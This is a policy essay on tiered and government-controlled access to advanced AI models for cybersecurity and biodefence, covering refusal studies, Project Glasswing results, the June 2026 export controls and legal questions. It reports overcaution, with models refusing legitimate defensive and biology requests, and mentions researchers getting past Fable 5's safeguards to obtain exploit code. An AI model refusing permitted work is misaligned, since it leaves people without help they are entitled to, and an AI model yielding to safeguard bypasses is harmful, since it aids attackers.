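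Cybersecurity provides evidence that a user's own word is a poor substitute for a credential. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the mention from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the difference was not just due to people mentioning authorisation more often when they asked for riskier things.

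Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, because attackers make them too. Newer models may behave differently. But it is reasonable for a model to discount a claim it can't check, and a company that has verified the user could provide evidence that the claim is true.

### Differential access

Wybitul's framework is mainly about whether a user is safe to help. Differential access, an idea from cybersecurity, aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Its supporters argue that restrictions won't stop attackers for long, because attackers can use open-weight models, steal stronger ones or build their own. They say defenders will fall behind if companies refuse to help them too. Supporters therefore want companies to choose which defenders to help and make sure those defenders can use the help.

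How open a company should be depends on the capability:

- It can **promote access** to low-risk capabilities, by releasing them to everyone and encouraging defenders to adopt them, for example with subsidies.
- It can **manage access** to riskier ones, by vetting users, limiting what each can do and monitoring them.
- It can **deny by default** the most dangerous ones, and admit only a few defenders under strict security. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments would use the model.

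Even under the strictest option, some defenders should benefit. A government might keep a powerful model to itself but use it to test the defences of hospitals and power companies.

The choice of defenders depends on how much other people rely on them and whether they can use the model safely. These don't always go together. A small water company may be essential to a town but have nobody who could run an advanced security model, so a finished product or an outside service would help it more than direct access. A software maker with a good security team can protect all its customers at once, so its B in the formula is very large.

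Project Glasswing began close to "deny by default", while the Cyber Verification Program is nearer to managed access. In August 2026 Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, which is a way of promoting adoption. The company described Glasswing as giving defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Tolomia reported that in the summer Anthropic expected rivals to catch up in roughly six to twelve months.

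### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Glasswing's results come from partners using Mythos to examine their own systems and from Anthropic using it to scan open-source software. Only the partners' results directly show what happens when a company gives outsiders access.

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in roughly a month. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, and it withheld most details to avoid exposing unfixed flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

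Mozilla's results are more informative because they include repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. A few months earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the older Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. The increase suggests that the restricted model helped Mozilla more than the older one did, although the two searches may not have involved the same effort.

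The benefits also spread beyond the organisations with access. According to Tolomia, large US banks passed what they learned to smaller banks that could not use the model. Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings within the project, but later let partners share them with regulators, software maintainers and the public.

#### The open-source count

The figures for open-source software are much more detailed. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) follows each finding from discovery to repair:

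| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The largest number is the least meaningful because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, it includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but this rate includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported to them, which means they had released a fix, though users may not have installed it.

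The harshest assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.6% of all findings. That percentage is unfair because Anthropic had not yet told any maintainer about most of the findings. The gap between the ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 is a legitimate complaint, though the ledger names the software only after a waiting period, which may account for some of the difference.

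VulnCheck also noted that duplicates had jumped from two to 1,670 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of its own findings. Garrity (2026) gives better evidence for VulnCheck's worry in an earlier audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which found 18 vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

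Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. The results were worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. By November, its maintainer had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rating the other six as low severity.

#### Why so few fixes?

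People can't check and repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. Anthropic said in October that its capacity to validate findings was the bottleneck (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The company launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This moves some of the work to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and several had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

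Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, which Anthropic attributed largely to customers repairing their own code rather than waiting for a volunteer to do it. They were using Opus 4.7, a generally available model, so this is evidence that AI helps defenders but not that they needed a restricted tier. It does suggest that a company choosing whom to admit to a restricted tier should favour organisations that own the software and have staff to fix it.

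The number of attacks Glasswing prevented is harder to measure. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck took this as a reason to doubt that the flaws were very dangerous, but the number would also be low if Glasswing had succeeded and defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

### Biodefence

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* similarly argues that people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats should gain an advantage from the company's best models. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens synthetic DNA orders to catch dangerous ones. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the model could help it develop medical countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to speed up vaccine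 development.

The announcement describes plans and hopes but gives no measured results. This is understandable, because the programme was just starting and biodefence takes longer to evaluate than software security. Mozilla can fix a browser and send users the update within weeks, while a vaccine candidate has to go through laboratory work and trials. For now, supporters have to estimate B in biology, the field where H could be largest, from what the model might do.

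### What analysts need

Analysts working on arms control, intelligence or nuclear safeguards (checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons) need help interpreting evidence, rather than the working procedures a laboratory scientist wants. They have fragments such as purchase records, satellite images and official statements. From these, they try to judge whether equipment could have an innocent use, whether a government's explanation is technically plausible, and how long the next stage might take.

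Analysts can often use answers that contain no instructions, so helping them is less dangerous than providing a laboratory protocol. But a list of the signs that reveal a weapons programme also shows a government what to hide. Analysts may also ask a model which of several published claims is correct, and the US "no comment" policy on nuclear secrets exists to prevent that kind of confirmation.

The closest evidence that refusals hinder such work comes from the student cybersecurity competition, where Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 34.3% of requests for help analysing malicious software but none of those about reading system logs. An analyst who has to discuss a weapon to understand it might well be refused too. But the students were defending computer networks, and the two biology benchmarks tested research tasks, so none of these studies shows how often a model refuses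 to help someone checking compliance with a nuclear treaty.

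## The case for giving everyone the same answers

Some critics of tiered access think a model's answer should depend on the request, not on who makes it. Some of them want models to refuse the most dangerous requests from everyone, including scientists with excellent credentials, while others want models to give anyone who asks whatever textbooks and journals already contain.

An answer is worth giving if (1 − p) × B > p × H, where p is the share of people asking who are malicious, B is the benefit to each honest user, and H is the expected harm added by each malicious user. Vetting users lowers p, but sometimes that doesn't change whether the company should answer. Suppose the answer is already in a textbook and, to use invented numbers, repeating it saves each honest user $100 of work and adds $10 of expected harm for each malicious user. The company should then answer unless more than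 about 91% of the people asking are malicious. But when misuse could cause a catastrophe, vetting may never bring p low enough to justify an answer.

### Refusing everyone

AI companies already apply the strict view to some requests. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids all users, including members of its access programmes, from designing, making or deploying biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from making a biological or chemical agent more harmful.

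Anthropic's reasoning is clearest in cybersecurity. After restoring access to Fable 5 in summer 2026, it published a list of activities that the model's filters should block for everyone, including ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. It chose activities that help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for avoiding detection, which can show whether an organisation's security software works. It blocks these too because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

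*BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recommends something similar for a very small part of biology. Developers would remove the most dangerous topics from the training data and make models refuse questions about them from anyone except researchers checking that the removal had worked. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could still get help with the next most dangerous topics, so SecureBio's researchers support tiers for most dual-use work.

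Keeping knowledge out of a model fits the strict view well, since the model can't reveal to a trusted user what it never learned. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that filtering protein models' training data weakened the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but that further training might restore the weakened ones.

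People with good credentials can be dangerous. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases are a reason to doubt that a laboratory post makes someone safe to help, though they don't prove that any of the scientists wanted a weapon, since such research may have an innocent purpose.

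The evidence of uplift is less clear than the strict view might suggest. *BioTIER* cites a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. Many participants failed to finish with or without AI, which made any benefit harder to detect. The models did seem to help with some individual steps. Models have improved a great deal since, and Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give significant uplift. Still, the strict view depends partly on a judgement about harm that nobody has observed, while scientists can already describe the work they have lost.

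### Keeping public knowledge open

Scientists had many complaints when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) described asking it to help rewrite salmon, a widely used program that estimates gene activity from sequencing data, in another programming language. The filter immediately blocked the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already rewritten several similar programs, mostly with help from Opus models, and later finished the new version of salmon. The job required programming skill and would not have taught anyone how to handle a dangerous organism.

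Even people close to the company thought the filters were too strict. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped they would improve. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist there, mocked the model for turning away people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

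Some of the anger had little to do with biology. Anthropic had also planned to make Fable less helpful to users who asked for help developing advanced AI models, without telling them. pharmaphorum's report conflated these hidden limits with the biology filter, but the programmer Simon Willison, summarising Wired's reporting, describes them as applying to AI development (Willison, 2026). Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible.

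The complaints about biology continued after Anthropic improved Fable's filter in August. In September bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reported that Opus 5.5 had refused a question about a laboratory method used to identify microbes in patient samples. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it, so the refusal didn't keep the information from anyone. A molecular biologist gave the two best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. The scores are weak evidence of which model is best, because they cover only one question and the biologist who graded the answers also wrote it.

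The researcher also found the filters inconsistent. In the same week, Claude refused to explain the basic term *k*-mer (a short piece of a genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

These examples support the open view's main argument that refusing to repeat public knowledge burdens honest users and barely hinders attackers. Anthropic accepts this argument for parts of cybersecurity. Its filters are not meant to block security practices that schools teach or Wikipedia describes. The company also wants Fable to find software flaws that other widely available models can find, and to refuse only when its help would go further than theirs.

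What counts as public changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found it before then would have given an attacker a major advantage, but every security scanner now detects it, so finding it today would give an attacker nothing new. Companies that base their rules on what is public therefore have to keep relaxing them as knowledge spreads.

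The open view is less convincing when a model does more than repeat a fact. Unlike a journal article, a model can help a user work out why an experiment failed and what to try next, and Anthropic's experts thought most of the danger lay in that kind of sustained help. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), from a community of protein-modelling researchers, mentions another worry, that skilled attackers might combine chatbots with specialised biological software. That combination could be new even if every component were already public.

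Anthropic also had a practical reason for blocking so much at launch. It says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. The drawbacks of releasing it early fell mostly on biologists.

### Who gets left out

Openness also appeals to people who think access programmes favour large, well-connected institutions. Project Glasswing started with some of the largest technology companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

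The security practitioner Graham Helton ran into Anthropic's new cyber filters in April. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) noted that Mythos was available only to those "hand-selected by Anthropic". Individuals can now apply for Defense Access but not for the higher tiers, so an independent tester with 20 years of experience can't get the exploit help that a new employee of an approved testing firm might get.

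For a time, Anthropic could use its own models for biology work that it blocked for outside scientists. When it launched Fable, it said that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times faster and had found promising drug candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described further results from Mythos and Opus models and acknowledged that the company's most capable model still blocked life-science research. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives some outsiders access. But a company that does research and also decides which other researchers may use its best tools has a conflict of interest.

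#### Limits by country

A user's nationality can matter more than any credential. On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos. According to Patro, Anthropic could no longer legally provide them to anyone who was not a US citizen, including those on its own staff. The company had no practical way to check every user's citizenship, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

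The shutdown also took the models away from defenders. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) presented it as an example of a dilemma, since the same tools can help both attackers and defenders. The government lifted the controls after a few weeks. Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again, but at first restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations. A hospital in Kenya with an excellent security team would have had to wait, while a less careful American company might have got access.

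Researchers in poorer countries may have trouble getting credentials even when no rule excludes them. For example, a small public health laboratory investigating an unfamiliar outbreak might have no compliance department to fill in an application, and its government might not issue certificates for handling dangerous pathogens. A large American university would have the paperwork, and also many virologists who could answer the same questions. The small laboratory would benefit more from the model's help but would find it harder to prove that it should have access.

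The strict view would not make the two laboratories equal, because the university could still ask its own experts if the model refused both. Under the open view, the small laboratory would get help with published knowledge, though perhaps not with the detailed troubleshooting it needs most during an outbreak.

### Judging the request

A company that treats all its users alike still has to decide which requests to answer. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) offer a method in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of the team worked at the AI security company Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research.

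They found that three leading models refused one request and complied with another that asked for exactly the same actions. Only the introductions differed. An attacker can easily write a more innocent introduction, so Linder and colleagues asked security experts to ignore what users said about their intentions and judge the technical work itself. They collected harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests, then looked for similar ones that seemed to deserve different answers. This led them to five properties:

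| Property | What it measures | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none | All or nearly all |
| Offensive Risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be | Negligible | Catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | How much security expertise the answer shows | That of a non-expert | That of an expert with ten or more years' experience |
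| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible | Essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make such a request | Almost never | Routinely |

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the answer would improve an attacker's chances, and risk indicates how much harm a successful attack would do. These three ratings give a rough estimate of H. The benefit to one defender and the number of defenders who ask give an estimate of the total good the answer could do. Complexity also affects this benefit, because an expert answer can help a defender who lacks expertise.

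For example, if a user asks a model to scan a private program for common flaws, the model contributes little to an attack. If it also writes an exploit, it contributes meaningfully. If it then finds targets and runs the exploit against them, it would be carrying out nearly all of the attack.

The ratings can also differ between requests that look alike. Linder and colleagues compared two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a network device. Three established systems for classifying attacks put both requests in the same categories, but the experts rated the Windows request as less risky, less technically demanding and much more common among honest users.

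A company still has to choose its own limits. A very restrictive company might answer only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, while a more permissive one could weigh all five properties. Users could see why the model refused them, and two people who sent the same request would get the same result.

#### What the request leaves out

Ignoring claims of good intent makes sense, since attackers often have a reason to pose as defenders. But ignoring admissions of bad intent seems to go too far, because defenders rarely have a reason to pose as criminals. Anthropic's rule against requests with a stated malicious purpose relies on this difference.

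The ratings also depend on judgement. Experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks required, and their estimates of how often defenders make a request reflected where they had worked. Linder and colleagues suggest combining several experts' ratings and using data on actual requests. A company would also need an automatic rating system, which the researchers have not built.

Rating requests one at a time also misses attacks spread over many requests. To detect these, a company has to know at least which requests come from the same user. Linder and colleagues would also like to measure the gap between the user's skill and the skill in the answer, but a single request usually doesn't reveal how skilled the user is.

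For these reasons, they still see a place for tiered access. Verification could range from basic registration to full know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and a company could set looser limits for users it had verified more thoroughly. It could also give some users a partial answer. The credential would add information that can't be learned from the request itself, which the five properties would describe.

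### A floor of refusals with tiers above it

Supporters of tiered access can accept the strongest part of each view. Models would refuse the most dangerous requests from almost everyone, share textbook knowledge with anyone, and use credentials only to decide on requests in between. *BioTIER* recommends this arrangement for biology, and Anthropic's cyber rules follow a similar pattern.

Penetration testing is an intermediate case because it is legitimate only with the system owner's permission. Anthropic expected Fable to block it for everyone until the company had better ways to limit such help to trusted users. A good system of credentials could therefore replace equal refusal in this case.

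Even the limits that apply to everyone can change. An earlier version of the terms for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program described prohibited activities as "almost always used maliciously" and said that the programme's self-service application could not unlock them. The current terms allow approved red teams to imitate real attackers and develop offensive tools, which may include some of what Fable blocks for everyone. Anthropic also says it may adjust its Usage Policy for certain government customers if it thinks the remaining safeguards are adequate. A government could therefore get an exception that a university could not, even if both had equally good reasons.

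Supporters of tiered access answer the complaint about unequal access by proposing fairer checks. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter interviewed more than 20 experts about specialised biological software. Carter recommends matching restrictions to each tool's risk and balancing security against fair access. Companies and others that host the tools would publish clear criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and apply them consistently. Funders would offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, so that good safeguards don't depend on a large budget.

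Published criteria would let rejected applicants see what their applications lacked and let outsiders check whether famous institutions get special treatment. But they wouldn't help someone who can't meet them. Defense Access and the manual approvals that Wybitul suggested are routes for people without an institution or the usual certificates. A biology programme could also accept published work or a reference from a scientist it has already verified. It would have to check this evidence as carefully as it checks a university's, because an attacker without an institution would apply by the same route.

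## The case for government control of access

Under both tiered access and uniform rules, a company decides who gets help. Some people think governments should make that decision when the help could contribute to a weapon, as they already do with nuclear secrets.

One argument for government control is that governments can learn more about applicants than AI companies can. Anthropic can check an applicant's passport, business registration and professional certificates. But an intelligence agency may know that the applicant's employer buys equipment for a foreign army, and may be unable to tell Anthropic without exposing a source. Before granting a clearance, officials can also search police and financial records and interview people who know the applicant.

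Governments also have a better claim to decide. If a company gives an attacker access, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. Voters can remove a government, and courts can overrule it. A company has commercial reasons to approve large customers, and an applicant it rejects can try a competitor.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports letting the government block unsafe releases if the process is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company said the order it had just received did not meet this standard.

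### The export controls of June 2026

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos. This applied even inside the United States, where export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as a "deemed export". The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect at once, so Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

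| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched both models | The general public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for foreign persons | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | The department exempted "certain trusted partners" | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | The department ended the licence requirement | The general public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

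The exemption of 26 June replaced a nationality test with a list of approved organisations, which for a few days gave Mythos a tier that required the government's approval to enter. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to DW. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*.

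OpenAI went through something similar when the government asked it to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI started with a small group, told the government who was in it, and called the arrangement a short-term step.

In a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had led to "significant progress" on the risks. His letter of 30 June then removed the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), 18 days after the controls began.

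#### Was the order justified?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models tested could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the technique gave attackers almost no additional help, and the government interrupted the work of a great many people to prevent very little harm.

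Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials may have known of a foreign group trying to misuse the models. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders can't tell whether the government had better information than Anthropic or had misjudged the report.

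To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users worldwide got a stricter model because of a US decision whose reasons they could not read.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a common scale for judging such bypasses. It would score how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would let a government explain the technical part of its decision, though the government would still need secret information about who is planning an attack.

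A user's nationality is also weak evidence of whether they are safe to help. Nationality matters in export law because the government is trying to keep technology from foreign armies and intelligence services. But the military intelligence rule that the department cited names particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered every foreign person.

#### A disputed legal basis

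Lawyers at Mayer Brown saw no precedent for an order this broad and questioned whether export law allowed it. The law defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify one. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the provider did not hand over its source code or technology. People who use Claude send it requests over the internet and never receive the model.

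The Remote Access Security Act, which was before Congress when the order was issued, would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the department's authority. The controls have since ended, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The *Progressive* case ended similarly, when the government withdrew before a higher court could rule.

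Congress has also made export decisions unusually hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the general statute that lets people ask courts to review federal agencies' actions. Someone can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the government's legal authority, but not just that officials weighed the evidence badly. This weakens the claim that governments answer to courts, at least when they use export law.

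### When officials help review applicants

The government no longer requires a licence for Mythos, but it still helps decide who gets some kinds of access. It takes part in reviewing every organisation that applies for Specialized Access, the highest cybersecurity tier, and Anthropic says this makes the reviews take longer.

The government also helped to develop Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when the first scientists joined, the company had not named the agency involved or published its admission criteria. Scientists can now apply. Officials have an obvious interest in High-risk Use, the more sensitive of the programme's two grants, but Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 does not describe a government review of applications for it.

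A government agency could help an AI company screen applicants by sharing information the company can't get itself. Suppose Ruth, whose university laboratory tests medical devices, gets permission from a power company to test its control systems. She applies for Specialized Access for her team of eight. Anthropic can confirm the permission and read the team's publications. But an agency might know that one of the eight recently worked for an institute that secretly serves a foreign army, and could advise Anthropic to exclude that person.

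The agency might instead have confused the researcher with someone of the same name. Ruth could correct the mistake if she knew about it, but the evidence is secret and Anthropic's published terms don't promise her an explanation. She can reapply after seven days with better proof of the team's skills, but that wouldn't correct the mistake.

People who hold clearances have more protection. When the Energy Department proposes to revoke a Q clearance, its regulations entitle the holder to written reasons, a hearing and an appeal. The reasons may leave out secret details, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have rarely questioned the final judgement about whether someone can be trusted. Even so, an official other than the one who raised the concern has to consider the holder's answer. A joint review by a company and an agency could offer the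 same protections.

Such reviews also work only if information flows in both directions. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant bypasses quickly, and share its findings on misuse before publishing them. These promises help the government understand the models, but they don't give Anthropic any of the secret information about people that is supposed to justify the government's role.

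### Models for cleared staff

Governments can avoid some of these problems by giving AI models to people they have already vetted. R&D World reported that in November 2024 Anthropic, the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business arranged to provide Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. The systems involved were rated up to Impact Level 6, which allows them to hold information classified up to Secret.

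In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. These laboratories design and maintain the US nuclear arsenal, so many of their staff hold security clearances. That June, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies.

A classified network controls who can reach the model and where its answers can go. Agency staff log in from approved buildings and machines, and they can't copy an answer to a private email account without breaking rules that carry criminal penalties. The agency, rather than the AI company, can watch for misuse.

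A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will also refuse them on a secure network, unless its developer changes the training or the filters. Anthropic made some changes of this kind and said that Claude Gov refuses less often when working with classified information. An intelligence analyst who asks for a summary of a secret report on a missile programme needs such a model, because an ordinary one may refuse because of the subject or the markings. But a model that summarises secret documents will not necessarily help design a weapon, and Anthropic has not published refusal rates that would show which kinds of request Claude Gov still refuses.

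The need-to-know rule is harder to apply to a model than to a filing cabinet. If an agency lets a model search documents from two compartments, the model could combine facts from both in an answer to a physicist who may see only one. The agency can prevent this by limiting each search to documents that the user may read, but not if it has trained the model on all of them. Someone must also decide how to mark each answer, as the Energy Department's rules on computer output already require.

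Much government science involves no secrets and needs no special network. Describing its partnership with the Energy Department, Anthropic says that Claude can help with research on nuclear technology and early warning of pandemics, and can draw on fifty years of the department's research. Most defenders and many analysts work outside government, so a vaccine researcher at a university or an arms-control specialist at a charity does not benefit from a model at Los Alamos.

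### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

The June order treated the model as what needed control, but the Atomic Energy Act might apply to a single answer. Restricted Data is "born secret", so the Act, read literally, would cover a correct, undisclosed fact about weapon design as soon as a model produced it, even if the developer had trained the model only on public sources.

There is a good argument for reading the Act to cover machine-written answers. A foreign weapons programme can use a correct answer whether a physicist or a computer wrote it. If machine-written answers were exempt, anyone could get around the Act by asking a model to rediscover a secret.

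An invented example shows why such a rule would be hard to apply. A Cake Office keeps secret that the national honey cake contains orange peel. A chatbot trained on ordinary cookbooks tells one customer that the missing ingredient is orange peel, another that it is cinnamon and a third that it is rum. Only the first answer is secret, but the chatbot's owner can't know that, because the classification guide is secret too. The office would confirm the recipe if it ordered the owner to delete only the first answer, and would suppress two wrong guesses if it ordered the owner to delete all three.

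The office could instead ask the owner to block all questions about the missing ingredient. Anthropic's nuclear filter, which it built with the Energy Department, similarly acts on types of conversation without revealing which answers are correct.

The existing procedure would also be too slow. Having the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy rule on each piece of private information works for an occasional inventor, but not for a model that answers millions of people a day.

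Criminal liability would probably be rare, because the Act requires a reason to expect harm, and a company that does not know whether its model's answer is correct would seldom have one. An exception might be a company that did nothing after officials warned it that its model was revealing real secrets.

The Act doesn't cover other weapons, and biology, chemistry and cybersecurity have no equivalent of Restricted Data. The rules for other secrets don't apply to purely private work, so the government could not classify an answer about a virus from a private company's model. It would have to rely on export law, persuade the company, or ask Congress for a new statute.

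### The free-speech objection

A government that decides who may receive a model's answer restricts information before anyone receives it. American courts are especially suspicious of such restrictions, but they would first have to decide whether the constitutional protection of speech covers a model's answers.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), argue that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output because the people who build and use a model have rights, even though the model itself has none. They emphasize users, who have a right to receive information and often use a model's words in their own speech. On this view, a government order that a company's model stop answering a scientist restricts the scientist's rights as well as the company's.

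Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no person with constitutional rights communicates through a model's answer, because the model's developers do not choose what it will say and often can't predict it. If he is right, governments could regulate dangerous answers much as they regulate other dangerous products. His argument fits a long, newly generated answer better than one that repeats a textbook passage, because a human author wrote that passage to communicate.

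A similar question arose in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that required a licence to publish encryption software. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing could take place.

The objection is strongest against rules that cover published facts and weakest against rules that cover sustained, practical help with a weapon, which resembles the work of an accomplice. It also applies only to governments. The Constitution lets Anthropic refuse to answer anyone, but it may not let the government order Anthropic to refuse. An informal government request, like the one OpenAI received, is a harder case because the company can say that it agreed, which leaves users who lose access with no order to challenge.

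### Rules in Congress, Europe and among allies

The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether the Commerce Department can control remote use. The department would still have to write the rules on who should have access, which it could do in public or through private letters.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department chose to regulate access to computer chips through a published rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres must investigate who their customers are and who owns them, a form of know-your-customer (KYC) check. The rule covers the computing power needed to train advanced models, not questions to a finished one. It took effect on publication, but the public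 has 60 days to comment.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which explains how developers can comply, lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard and leaves the vetting to the company. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it has little bearing on models for cleared staff.

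In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. Officials can learn from such tests how dangerous a model is, but the tests don't give them a say in who can use it.

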